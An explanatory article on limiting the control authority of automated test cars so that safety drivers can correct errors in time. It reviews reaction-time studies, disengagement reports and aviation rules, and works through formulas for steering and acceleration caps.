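# Limiting what an automated test car may do so that its safety driver can always take over

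## What does it mean to limit an automated test car's control authority?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a car without continuous human input. Developers test unfinished versions of these systems on public roads with a trained safety driver in the driver's seat, who watches the system and takes over when it errs. Official texts also call this person an "operator" or "fallback test driver". Many developers also cap how hard the software may steer, brake or accelerate, so that the safety driver has time to correct a wrong move.

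Control authority is how much steering, braking or acceleration a system is able and permitted to command. An authority limit is a cap the developer sets on those commands, below what the car could physically do.

Supervised testing continues even though some cars now need no supervision. According to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026), the public could already summon a fully driverless car in ten US cities, while Motional, a Hyundai-backed robotaxi developer, was still carrying its passengers on the Las Vegas Strip under supervision.

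### The safety driver as backstop

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the usual arrangement. Waymo's operators monitor the software in traffic while it navigates, plans a path and works the controls. If they see a conflict developing, they disengage the software and drive the car themselves. Only a tiny fraction of disengagements are related to safety, but some prevent a possible collision.

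The safety driver must always be able to override the system, meaning that their input on the wheel or a pedal defeats its command. Aurora, a US developer best known for self-driving trucks, told California's transportation commission around 2018 how it guaranteed this. According to its slides, *We Do Self-Driving Cars*, the driver's physical input takes precedence over electronic commands even if the software fails to release control. A mechanical emergency disconnect also returns the car's control units to their factory configuration. A second employee, the co-pilot, watches the software and warns the driver of misbehaviour that the car's displays might not show.

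Aurora kept this safety concept apart from the one for its eventual product, because the operator of a test car must always be able to take control, while the people on board a driverless car must not be able to interfere. Limits that a developer derives from human reactions therefore belong to the testing phase, when a safety driver has to be able to take over.

### Why an alert driver is not enough

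An override gives the driver's input priority over the software's, but it doesn't make the driver react sooner. For test cars, the relevant reaction time runs from the start of a wrong manoeuvre to the driver's first corrective input. During that time, the car does whatever the software commands.

If a small steering error points a car half a degree off course at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car drifts sideways at about 0.2 metres per second. With one metre between its side and the next lane, it takes more than four and a half seconds to reach that lane. An attentive driver will notice the drift and can correct it with a light touch on the wheel.

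Suppose the software turns the wheel as fast as the motor allows, and the car's lateral (sideways) acceleration reaches 5 m/s². This is a violent turn, but tyres can manage it on a dry road. Ignoring the moment that the turn takes to build up, the car covers the metre to the edge of its lane in about 0.6 seconds and has moved two and a half metres sideways after one second. Even if the driver is watching the road with both hands on the wheel, the car leaves its lane before the driver's correction can take effect.

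In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Beth Osyk argued that a developer should make a safety case before testing in traffic. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the testing is acceptably safe. The developer has to show that the supervisor is alert and responds in time, and that the system fails in ways a human can supervise. Training and rest can help with the first requirement but not the second, which depends on the machine.

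Aurora's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2022) describes how the company limits what it calls the system's "control authority" so that the software cannot do things its operators might be unable to control. The company writes that its operators are well trained, "but they are still humans, with human reaction times". Its steering limits guard against rollover and leaving the lane. Its braking limits guard against locked wheels, skidding, jackknifing and being hit from behind by a vehicle that is following too closely. The safety driver can do little to correct that last danger, because releasing the brake late does not restore the gap.

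An authority limit improves what automotive safety standards call controllability, which is how likely a driver is to avoid harm once a fault has occurred. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics, engineers assess controllability together with how severe the harm would be and how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters. A cap on steering makes a software fault easier for the driver to handle, but no less likely to occur.

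Limiting the car's control authority turns fast errors, such as a jerk, into slower ones, such as a drift. This gives the safety driver more time to take over, but a bored driver tends to overlook slow errors, and the extra time helps only if the driver is watching.

### Three kinds of restriction

Developers restrict test cars in several ways, and the word "limit" gets attached to all of them.

**Limits on how hard the system may act** cap the torque on the steering column, the steering rate (how fast the wheel turns), the car's acceleration in any direction, or its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³). A low jerk limit makes a manoeuvre build up slowly. In the example above, a lateral acceleration cap of 2 m/s² would lengthen the 0.6 seconds to 1 second, and a jerk limit would add more time.

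Steering caps usually have to account for speed. Lateral acceleration equals the square of the speed divided by the turn radius, so a wheel angle that is harmless in a car park is dangerous on a motorway. The test car in Route 25, a recent Portuguese project, has a separate module, called a safety monitor, that supervises the driving software. According to *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026), the monitor reacts when the steering wheel is more than 175 degrees from centre while the car is moving faster than 25.2 km/h. For a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, those thresholds correspond to a lateral acceleration of nearly 4 m/s². The monitor also checks the steering rate and has a speed threshold of 40 km/h that applies at any steering angle.

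When a command is excessive, Route 25's monitor disengages the automated system and warns the safety driver, rather than reducing the command. The driver must then take over at an awkward moment. The project's own engineers analysed these interventions and listed sudden disengagement as a hazard in itself, because it surprises and stresses the driver. The tests took place in a restricted area without other traffic, where a clumsy handover poses little danger.

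A developer can also prohibit a whole class of manoeuvre, such as evasive swerves into the next lane, however gently the software might perform them. The usual reason is to guard against false positives, in which the system detects a hazard that does not exist. If the car swerves to avoid a pedestrian who isn't there, it creates a real danger, and the driver, who sees an empty road, has no warning that the swerve is coming.

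In practice, this overlaps with the caps on force. A rule against last-moment swerves is unnecessary if the permitted steering rate is too low to perform one. But a car under a no-swerve rule may still be able to turn the wheel hard enough to create a danger in some other way.

One way to limit a test car's control authority is to restrict where and how fast the system drives. Engineers call the conditions in which a system may operate its operational design domain. In December 2022 Aurora tested on public roads in Pennsylvania, California and Texas with speed limits from 25 to 75 mph. It accepted light to medium snow and rain, but would stop driving autonomously in heavy fog or on ice if it had doubts about safety. Its software will not engage outside a mapped boundary. On closed ground, organisers can control conditions more tightly. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024), an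 account of one research project's public demonstrations, describes organisers who decided in advance what traffic the prototypes would meet and kept outsiders away from their driving corridors. Track marshals carried a radio emergency stop.

Limiting an automated test car's control authority means capping the force its system can apply and banning certain manoeuvres. These limits change what a wrong command can do. Restricting where the car drives affects which situations it gets into, but changes what a wrong command can do there only through lower speed.

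### One car, four modes: EDGAR

EDGAR, the Technical University of Munich's research car, is a Volkswagen Multivan with added cameras, radars, laser scanners and computers. Its designers change the limits on its control authority depending on its surroundings. Karle, Betz and colleagues (2023) list four driving modes in *EDGAR*.

In series-vehicle mode, the added hardware has no power and no connection to the car's sensors or controls, so EDGAR is an ordinary van. In measurement driving, the sensors and computers run, but the link to the steering, throttle and brakes stays disconnected. The team uses this mode to record data or to run the driving software in what it calls ghost mode, more commonly known as shadow mode. In shadow mode, the software cannot control the car, and the team records what the software would have done.

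Test runs on public roads use autonomous mode. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but only within limits on speed, acceleration, braking, lateral acceleration and steering rate. The safety driver can manually override the steering, brake and accelerator.

High-dynamic mode has no software limits on acceleration, braking or lateral acceleration. The software may use the maximum steering rate, and the van can reach 130 km/h. The team uses this mode only in testing areas.

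The van and driver can be the same in the third and fourth modes, but the consequences of a late correction differ. On a closed track, a car that swerves three metres too far will probably hit nothing, so the driver can safely react a second late. On a public road, the same swerve may take the car into oncoming traffic. The limits in autonomous mode therefore reflect how much room the driver has to correct an error, not what the software can do or how much its developers trust it.

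### The aviation precedent

Aircraft designers faced the same problem with autopilots. The US rule for transport aeroplanes, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, forbids a flight guidance system to cause hazardous loads or hazardous deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions, assuming that the pilot starts correcting "within a reasonable period of time". *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), specifies that period in seconds. It distinguishes a hardover, in which a control quickly moves to full displacement, from a slowover, in which it drifts away from the correct value and the crew may not notice. Testers check a hardover by fault injection, which means deliberately causing the failure to see whether the aircraft and pilot cope. They normally allow the pilot at least one second to recognise the failure. The pilot then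 waits another three seconds before acting in climb, cruise, descent or holding, or one second in manoeuvring flight and on approach. The FAA counts "reaction time" only from the moment of recognition, so its figures are not directly comparable with reaction times for test cars. After the full delay, at least four seconds in cruise and two on approach, the pilot must be able to restore a normal flight attitude without any dangerous manoeuvre. If that is impossible, the designer must change the system, and the remedies the FAA lists include limiting its authority, adding redundancy and monitoring for failures. Developers of test cars can use the same method but hardly the same delays, because a car at 90 km/h travels a hundred metres in four seconds, with about a metre to spare on either side.

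### What the limits cost

A cap limits the size of a command whether or not the command is right. If a child runs into the road and the software correctly commands full braking, the cap weakens that command as much as it would weaken full braking for a shadow. The safety driver can still press the pedal harder, but only after a human reaction time, the same delay the limit was meant to accommodate. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often the software's drastic commands are right, which nobody knows very well early in development. The question came to public attention in 2018, when an Uber test car with restricted emergency braking killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

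The other drawback is that the developer learns less from road tests. If the software may not brake or swerve hard on the road, those tests can't show how well it does either. The safety driver also steps in early, which hides what the software would have done next. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* acknowledges that what happens to a car with an operator on board may differ from what would have happened to the same car without one. Developers try to get the missing information in other ways. Aurora, for instance, stages dangerous encounters on closed tracks, such as a vehicle drifting out of the adjacent lane. It also flags every intervention by an operator and may replay it in simulation to see how the software would have coped alone. Such a replay, called a counterfactual simulation, estimates what would have happened had the driver not taken over. It needs a model of how everyone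 else on the road would have behaved, since in the recorded event they were reacting to the human.

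## How quickly and how reliably can a safety driver correct a wrong manoeuvre?

To set an authority limit, a developer needs to know how long a safety driver takes to correct a sudden error and how often the driver fails to correct one. Researchers have measured reaction times in many experiments, though mostly with ordinary drivers. Missed errors are harder to study because a reasonably good test car seldom makes a dangerous error.

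### The steps in a steering correction

To correct a steering error, a driver has to notice it, decide what to do, get a hand to the wheel and turn it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a simulator study from the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, timed these steps separately. Its figures are meant for court cases in which an expert has to say whether a driver could have avoided a crash.

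Timing started when the car's front wheel touched the centre line. On average, the drivers' hands began to move 0.37 seconds later, which includes the time to recognise the error and decide to steer. The drivers took another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering, and then 0.65 seconds to turn it as far as they were going to.

For test cars, reaction time ends at the first corrective input, so the comparable figure is the sum of the first two intervals, about 0.8 seconds. This is too low, because the car was already running wide before it touched the line. Turning the wheel takes additional time, and for part of that time the car is still heading the wrong way.

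Based on earlier research, the Ingolstadt team expects a driver who is already steering by hand to take 0.6 to 1.2 seconds to steer in an urgent and surprising situation, and 0.8 to 1.3 seconds to brake, because the foot has to change pedals. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute compared 160 sources and put braking reactions at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who strongly expected to have to brake, and at 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for drivers taken by surprise. A safety driver is somewhere in between, because they know the software makes mistakes but not when it will make the next one.

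### Drifting out of the lane

Researchers run most of these experiments in simulators because a real car that leaves its lane can crash, but BMW ran one on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a car that steered itself at about 65 to 70 mph while the participant sat in the driver's seat with both hands off the wheel. A trained safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals and a switch that made the car drift towards the right shoulder. Of the twenty participants, eight regularly used driver assistance and twelve had no experience of it. Each went through two drifts, the first with an urgent warning and the second without.

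Two videos were missing, so the results cover 18 drivers. They first steered between 417 and 1,435 milliseconds after the car began to move sideways, which is the reaction time a test-car developer needs to know. Regular users were no faster than novices. Everyone steered back, and the safety driver never had to act before the participant did, but in several cases a wheel crossed the shoulder marking.

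The participants reacted faster when they got a warning. The drift without a warning always came second, when they already knew what the car might do, so a missing warning may slow reactions more than the experiment showed.

The safety driver triggered a drift only when the participant was watching the road, no other vehicle was close and the shoulder was clear. BMW's figures therefore apply to attentive drivers. The clear shoulder may have slowed their reactions a little, because drivers in a follow-up study reacted faster when the car was close to another object. However, 18 people are too few to show how slow the slowest driver in a large test fleet might be.

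The Ingolstadt experiment gave drivers a harder problem. Its 32 participants, aged 24 to 46, sat in a shortened Volkswagen Golf on a moving platform. The car drove itself along a country road for almost nine kilometres without a fault, then entered a bend with a radius of 190 metres. A UN regulation limits such lane-keeping systems to 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration, but the bend required more at the car's speed. Because the car kept to this authority limit, it ran wide into the path of an oncoming vehicle, 2.75 seconds from a collision, and the driver had to correct it.

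One participant distrusted the system and was steering by hand. The other 31 all crossed into the oncoming lane, and 29 of them had their hands off the wheel when it happened. They spent an average of 1.91 seconds on the wrong side.

This result partly reflects how late the drivers' cues came. The car's warning sounded about a third of a second after the car crossed the line, and participants reported realising that they had to steer only when the car was close to the line or crossing it. People who wait for that cue can't stay in their lane, however quick they are. A safety driver faces a similar difficulty, because a wrong manoeuvre often starts out looking like a correct one.

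The Ingolstadt researchers give a total steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including the time spent turning the wheel. They calculated this range by adding up the 90% confidence intervals for the average length of each step, so it reflects uncertainty in the averages. Individual drivers varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.26 seconds for the first step and 0.23 for the second. If the two steps vary independently, a driver two standard deviations slower than average needs about 1.5 seconds to begin steering, compared with 0.8 for the average driver. A limit based on the average driver would leave a large share of drivers without enough time.

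### One hand on the wheel

Most of the Ingolstadt drivers had to lift their hands from their knees, a delay that a developer can avoid by having the safety driver keep a hand on the wheel. In *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021) tested how much this helps. They put 61 people in a Jeep Cherokee with a prototype lane-centring system, on a closed track at speeds of up to 110 km/h. Without warning, the car then applied a false torque, or twisting force, to the steering. The researchers varied its strength and how quickly it built up.

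Drivers with at least one hand on the wheel could control steering torque errors of up to 1.7 newton metres that built up at 5 newton metres per second. Such an error reaches full strength in about a third of a second, before most people can react. A resting hand probably helps because it resists the wheel's movement before the driver decides to act. Drivers with their hands off the wheel found it harder to recover.

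Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to producing a ready-made authority limit, since its results show, in physical units, what people can cope with. But the numbers are specific to that Jeep, because the same torque might turn the front wheels further in a car with different steering.

### Overpowering a system that steers the wrong way

A driver who reacts in time may still have to overpower the steering motor. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020), 48 people aged 20 to 30 drove a simulator at 60 km/h. They steered by hand until a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane about one second ahead, and then the automation swerved left around it. For a third of the participants, the steering motor was weak enough to overpower easily. Another third had a motor roughly three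 times as strong. For the rest, the researchers disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres during the swerve, so the driver could not steer.

After eight obstacles that the automation handled as designed, half of each group met a false positive, in which the car swerved into oncoming traffic although its own lane was empty. Three of eight drivers crashed with the weak motor, seven of eight with the strong motor, and all eight with the wheel disconnected. Drivers with the strong motor reported that they recognised the error but found it hard to override in time.

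When the swerve was correct, however, startled drivers tended to resist it, and those who could overpower the motor did worst, hitting 29 of 128 obstacles. Drivers with the strong motor hit 6 of 128, and drivers whose wheel was disconnected hit none.

These numbers allow a rough calculation of when weak steering is the better choice. Let *p* be the share of swerves that are false. The chance of a collision per swerve is then 0.227(1 − *p*) + 0.375*p* with the weak motor and 0.047(1 − *p*) + 0.875*p* with the strong one. The weak motor therefore leads to fewer collisions only if *p* is above about 0.26. An early prototype might well make that many false swerves, but a mature system should make far fewer. With only eight drivers in each false-swerve group, the true break-even point could easily be different.

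How the driver and the software share the wheel may affect reaction time too. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compares two arrangements in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. In shared control, the driver and the automation both apply torque to the wheel all the time, and the driver keeps correcting the car's path. In traded control, which is closer to the override in a test car, the automation steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough to take over. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road, and on every automated run the car tried to steer into a motorcycle without warning, an error researchers call a silent failure.

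Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later under traded control and got closer to a collision. The paper doesn't give the difference in seconds and describes the results as preliminary. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, because the researchers used a different signal in each arrangement to decide when a driver had reacted. Repetition is another weakness. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, which varied how soon the car would leave the road, warns that people who see the same few failures repeatedly become practised at dealing with them.

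Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the Delft drivers felt less in control on the runs where they reacted quickly. A safety driver who reports feeling in control is therefore not necessarily ready to act.

### Braking too hard and too little

Steering back into the lane comes naturally to drivers, but cancelling a needless emergency stop is counterintuitive because in many production cars the driver has to press the accelerator while a collision alarm is sounding.

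In the Ingolstadt study, the same 32 people were in a simulated car that mistook a turning vehicle for an obstacle and braked at 5 m/s², with a truck behind it. Seven participants pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Nine put a foot on the accelerator but never pressed it, seven pressed the brake, and nine didn't move their foot at all. The half who had read instructions on how to override false braking did no better than the others.

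The seven who succeeded took 0.82 seconds on average to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal, partly because most of them hesitated. In those 1.9 seconds, a car braking at 5 m/s² loses about 34 km/h. A page of instructions evidently isn't enough to make this correction a habit, but developers can rehearse it with safety drivers until it becomes one. Even a well-trained driver needs about a second, though, which may be too long if another vehicle is close behind.

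Software can also brake too late or too gently. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, November 2026) shows how drivers deal with this in everyday traffic. Its dataset contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. Wang and Zhou looked closely at 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following the vehicle ahead. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. If a log records only the disengagement, many drivers will therefore seem to have reacted later than they did.

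In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead at the moment of disengagement. Wang and Zhou compared the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in the five seconds before that moment and the five seconds after it. It was shorter afterwards in 78.5% of cases. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took control, because braking takes time to build up and to reduce the closing speed. A developer who plans only for the time until the driver touches the pedal will underestimate how much room the correction needs. The dataset can't be used to measure reaction times, because it doesn't record when the car's behaviour first became wrong.

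### A prompt correction can be the wrong size

Several of BMW's participants reacted so strongly that the safety driver in the passenger seat helped to stabilise the car. None lost control, but overcorrecting in heavy traffic could cause the collision the driver was trying to prevent. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that quick responses can come with abrupt braking, large sideways movements and smaller safety margins.

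Drivers are particularly likely to misjudge a correction if the car responds differently from when they last steered it. *Taking back control of an autonomous car affects human steering behavior* (2016), a Stanford University account, describes an experiment led by Holly Russell. Twenty-two drivers repeatedly made a lane change on a test track, and the car drove itself back to the start after each one. After four rounds, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so that a small movement of the wheel turned the car sharply, to imitate the more sensitive steering that drivers feel at higher speed.

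The researchers told the drivers about the change and let them try out the steering on a straight stretch first. The drivers still wobbled, turning the wheel too far and then not far enough. When the researchers restored the old ratio, the drivers had to adjust again and turned the wheel too little. They understood the change but still needed practice to adapt to it. Nobody missed the lane change, and a jump from 15:1 to 2:1 is far larger than a safety driver is likely to meet. Still, a safety driver who last steered in a car park may have to make the next correction at motorway speed.

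### What trained safety drivers have shown

Nearly all of these participants were ordinary drivers or students. A safety driver may react faster and more reliably than they did, having trained for the job, expecting errors and being able to keep a hand on the wheel. The Ingolstadt participants had just watched the car drive without a fault and had mostly taken their hands off the wheel. But a safety driver may watch a car for most of a working day, which could make their reactions slower and less reliable, while BMW's participants drove in stretches of about ten minutes and the Ingolstadt session lasted an hour.

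California's early testing rules required companies to report how long their professional drivers took to resume control after a failure. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Google's drivers averaged 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's drivers averaged 0.84 seconds over 487. Google had given its drivers formal training, which included a rain simulator and other hazards.

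The average reaction times are almost identical, but they were measured from an alarm. The car had already detected its own fault, so the driver did not have to notice it. When the software makes a wrong manoeuvre without detecting an error, no alarm sounds, and the reports contain no useful reaction times for such cases. Nissan entered zero seconds whenever a driver took over unprompted.

The times also vary widely. The standard deviation was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz, more than the average. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) lists the longest times as 2.2 seconds at Google and almost 8 at Mercedes-Benz. Volkswagen reported an average of 3.06 seconds and a maximum of 21, after discarding three even longer entries. The longest of those was 14,284 seconds, nearly four hours, and presumably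 reflects a logging problem. Companies had no standard method for measuring these times. Their averages are plausible, but nobody can tell which of the long times came from slow drivers and which from bad records, and a limit on the car has to protect against the slow drivers.

Lv and colleagues warn against expecting ordinary motorists to match trained drivers who are concentrating on the task. Delphi, for example, had its operators keep one hand on the steering wheel and the other on a switch that cut the power to the automated controls. An operator in that position does not need to reach for anything, and the Jeep experiment suggests that the hand on the wheel helps even before the operator reacts.

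The typical reaction time to an unannounced steering error is probably somewhat less than a second for an alert safety driver with a hand on the wheel. This is an inference from the experiments with ordinary drivers and the reports on alarms. Measuring it directly would require silent steering errors in a real test car with professional drivers who don't know when to expect them.

### When failures become rare

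All of these figures assume that the driver is watching. Koopman and Osyk argue that this assumption gets weaker as the software gets better. They treat the car and its safety driver as a single system, in which an incident occurs when the software fails and the driver doesn't put it right:

incidents per mile = software failures per mile × share of failures the driver does not correct

A safety driver who hasn't intervened for days has much less reason to pay attention than one who has to intervene every few minutes. Better software may therefore make the driver less reliable at correcting a wrong manoeuvre, so an improvement won't necessarily make testing safer.

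Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early prototype fails dangerously once every 100 miles and its busy driver misses one failure in 1,000. That gives one incident per 100,000 miles. A year later the software fails only once every 1,000 miles, but the bored driver misses one failure in 50. That gives one incident per 50,000 miles, so testing has become twice as dangerous even though the software is ten times as reliable. To keep testing as safe as it was, the driver would have to miss no more than one failure in 100.

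Koopman and Osyk distinguish five situations, according to how often the software fails:

1. **Constantly.** The car tries to leave the road every few seconds. It doesn't belong in public traffic, and the supervisor should end the test.
2. **Fairly often.** Another failure is likely within seconds or minutes, so the driver stays attentive. The main risks are a badly executed correction and, eventually, fatigue.
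3. **Infrequently.** The driver's attention slips, while failures are still common enough to be dangerous. Koopman and Osyk regard this as the most hazardous stage and call it the "valley of degraded supervision".
4. **Very rarely, and with a warning.** The car detects most of its own failures early enough to alert the driver, so even a fairly disengaged driver can cope.
5. **Practically never.** The driver is there in case this belief turns out to be wrong. How well such a driver would perform is hard to assess.

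Koopman and Osyk recommend tightening supervision as a prototype's failures become infrequent, with stricter checks on the safety driver's attention and continued training. The problem of supervision fades only when the software alone is nearly as safe as a human driver.

The curves behind this argument are hypothetical illustrations. The danger in the third situation depends on how steeply a trained safety driver's attention declines when nothing happens. Few people dispute that attention declines, but how steeply is much less certain.

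### The measured evidence

Google reported 69 occasions on which a safety driver took over unprompted for safety reasons, and it replayed them in simulation. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 would have ended in a collision. Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in that period, so a driver prevented a crash about once every 33,000 miles.

No car in the reports caused an accident during those 15 months, which suggests that the drivers caught every failure that would have led to one. But 13 catches are weak evidence of reliability, because a driver who misses one failure in ten would still catch 13 in a row about a quarter of the time. In February 2016, less than three months after the period ended, a Google car in autonomous mode sideswiped another vehicle that it had wrongly predicted would give way, though nobody was hurt.

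The same data allow a weak test of Koopman and Osyk's argument. By Lv and colleagues' count, Google's cars went from 744 miles per disengagement at the end of 2014 to more than 2,800 a year later. Over that period, its drivers' reaction times rose slightly as the company's total mileage grew (the correlation was 0.16, and 0.12 at Mercedes-Benz). Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust in the technology. The rise fits the argument, but mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reaction times. Because the mileage is the whole company's, the correlation can't show whether any individual driver became slower. An alarm also preceded every measurement, so the data don't show whether drivers became more likely to miss a failure that raised no alarm.

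Experiments with ordinary drivers find a larger effect as soon as people stop steering. In one study that the Ingolstadt researchers review, a sudden crosswind pushed the car towards the oncoming lane. Participants steering by hand reacted after 0.69 seconds on average, and those supervising the automation after 1.27 seconds. Another study found that when the automation ignored a braking vehicle ahead, drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving. But in a third, drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as in manual driving. The Ingolstadt team saw no such benefit in its own experiment, but its experienced participants had used driver assistance privately and had no training as supervisors.

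The problem gets worse the longer a drive lasts, because having too little to do makes drivers tired. Psychologists call this passive fatigue. Drawing on earlier studies, *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) predicted that the first signs would appear within about 15 minutes of automated driving without another task in its Ford simulator experiment. The 2026 study of scent and sound reminders chose 20 minutes of monotonous driving for similar reasons. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) reached the conclusion in its title from recordings of brain activity on a test track. L3 systems let drivers stop watching the road until the car signals them to take over, whereas a safety driver must always keep watching. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), another track study, examined whether conversation with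 an AI assistant could reduce passive fatigue.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, calls it a nearly universal finding that supervisors react more slowly the longer the automation has been driving. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, concluded that people make poor safety drivers and can't provide a reliable fallback. The experiments don't establish this for professionals who have short shifts, a co-pilot and a camera that monitors their gaze, but they don't refute it either, because they seldom last longer than an hour and almost never involve professionals.

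Developers can use the product formula to see which part of the problem an authority limit addresses. A driver may fail to correct an error because they weren't watching, as in the Tempe crash, or because the car moved too fast for them even though they were watching. Suppose each cause leaves one error in 100 uncorrected, for a total of two. A limit strict enough to give every attentive driver time to react would remove the error caused by speed. The one caused by inattention would remain, except where the slower error gives a distracted driver time to look up.

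## How is a limit calculated from the driver's reaction time?

To turn a reaction time into an authority limit, a developer assumes that the software gives the worst command the limit allows, then works out how far the car strays before an attentive driver stops the drift. The limit is too generous if the car strays farther than the room beside it permits.

### Drifting sideways on a straight road

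Suppose a car on a straight road suddenly steers towards the next lane. Its lateral acceleration rises at the jerk limit *j* until it reaches the lateral acceleration limit *a*, which takes *a*/*j* seconds, and then stays constant. The driver makes the first correction after the reaction time *t*. If the acceleration has reached its limit by then, the car's sideways speed is

*v* = *at* − *a*²/(2*j*)

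and it has moved sideways by

*y* = *at*²/2 − *a*²*t*/(2*j*) + *a*³/(6*j*²)

The first term in each formula describes a car that reaches full acceleration at once, and the other terms account for the gradual build-up. If the driver reacts before the acceleration reaches its full value, the formulas are *v* = *jt*²/2 and *y* = *jt*³/6.

When the driver reacts, the car is moving sideways at speed *v*. If the driver's steering produces an acceleration *b* in the opposite direction, the car travels a further *v*²/(2*b*) before the drift stops. The total deviation is therefore *y* + *v*²/(2*b*).

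In this example, *a* = 3 m/s², *j* = 5 m/s³ and *b* = 3 m/s². The values of *a* and *j* are common limits for driver assistance, and the value of *b* is based on the assumption that the driver corrects with the same acceleration as the system's error. The build-up lasts *a*/*j* = 0.6 seconds.

| Reaction time | Sideways speed at first correction | Distance by then | Further distance to stop the drift | Total deviation |
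|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 1.2 m/s | 0.29 m | 0.24 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.8 s | 1.5 m/s | 0.42 m | 0.38 m | 0.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 2.1 m/s | 0.78 m | 0.74 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.4 s | 3.3 m/s | 1.86 m | 1.82 m | 3.7 m |

Nearly half of the deviation comes after the driver has started to correct. A driver who takes 1.4 seconds to react instead of 0.7 ends up seven times as far off course.

A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. To keep it in the lane under these limits, the driver has to react within about 0.82 seconds. The average Ingolstadt participant needed roughly that long, so about half of such drivers would cross the line. A driver who needs 1.4 seconds, like the slowest of BMW's participants, would end up in the middle of the next lane.

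A car can cross the lane line without hitting anything. If a car of the same width is in the middle of the next lane, the two are 1.7 metres apart, and a driver who reacts within about a second can still avoid a collision. A developer has to decide whether the limit should prevent lane departures or only collisions. Preventing lane departures leaves the driver about 0.2 seconds less to react.

### What the calculation leaves out

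The most serious simplification is to assume that the driver's correction takes full effect instantly, which makes the limit far too high. In reality, the driver needs time to turn the wheel and the car needs time to respond. If the lateral acceleration swings steadily from 3 m/s² one way to 3 m/s² the other way in 0.3 seconds, the total deviation for a driver who reacts after 0.8 seconds grows from 0.8 to 1.3 metres. If the swing takes 0.65 seconds, as long as the Ingolstadt drivers took to turn the wheel, the deviation grows to 2 metres.

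The calculation is also too optimistic if the car was already off-centre when the error began, or if the road is too slippery for the driver to achieve 3 m/s². On a dry road, however, a driver can steer back harder. At 5 m/s², the deviation with a one-second reaction time falls from 1.5 to 1.2 metres. Many software errors will also produce milder commands than the worst the limit allows.

The formulas treat the car's angle to the road as small, which slightly overstates the drift. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car moving sideways at 1.5 m/s points less than three degrees off course, so this error is negligible.

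### From a reaction time back to a limit

A developer usually knows the room and the reaction time and wants to find the limit. Without a jerk limit, the total deviation *D* is (*at*²/2)(1 + *a*/*b*), and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (*b*/2)(√(1 + 8*D*/(*bt*²)) − 1)

With 0.85 metres of room, a driver reaction time of 1.4 seconds and a correction of 3 m/s², the software's acceleration must be capped at about 0.7 m/s². Adding a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ raises the cap only slightly, to just under 0.8 m/s², because such a small acceleration builds up quickly even with the jerk limit. If the driver reacts in one second, the cap without a jerk limit is 1.2 m/s².

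These caps would make a test car nearly useless on many roads. At 30 metres per second, a car capped at 0.7 m/s² could not follow a bend with a radius below about 1,290 metres, and a car capped at 1.2 m/s² could not follow one below 750 metres. Ordinary main roads have much tighter bends.

One solution is to limit how far the car's steering departs from the road's curve. At 30 metres per second, a bend with a 500-metre radius requires a lateral acceleration of 1.8 m/s². With a permitted departure of 0.7 m/s² either way, the software could command anything from 1.1 to 2.5 m/s², and the driver would have about as much time to correct an error as on a straight road. But the part of the software that applies the limit needs data on the road's curvature. If that data comes from the same faulty map or camera image that the driving software uses, the limit will not block the resulting steering error.

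A developer may also set a higher limit at low speeds, because slow roads have tighter bends and low-speed collisions usually do less harm. The formula does not require this, since an acceleration of 3 m/s² moves a car sideways by the same distance in one second at any speed. A limit on the steering angle, however, must become stricter as speed increases.

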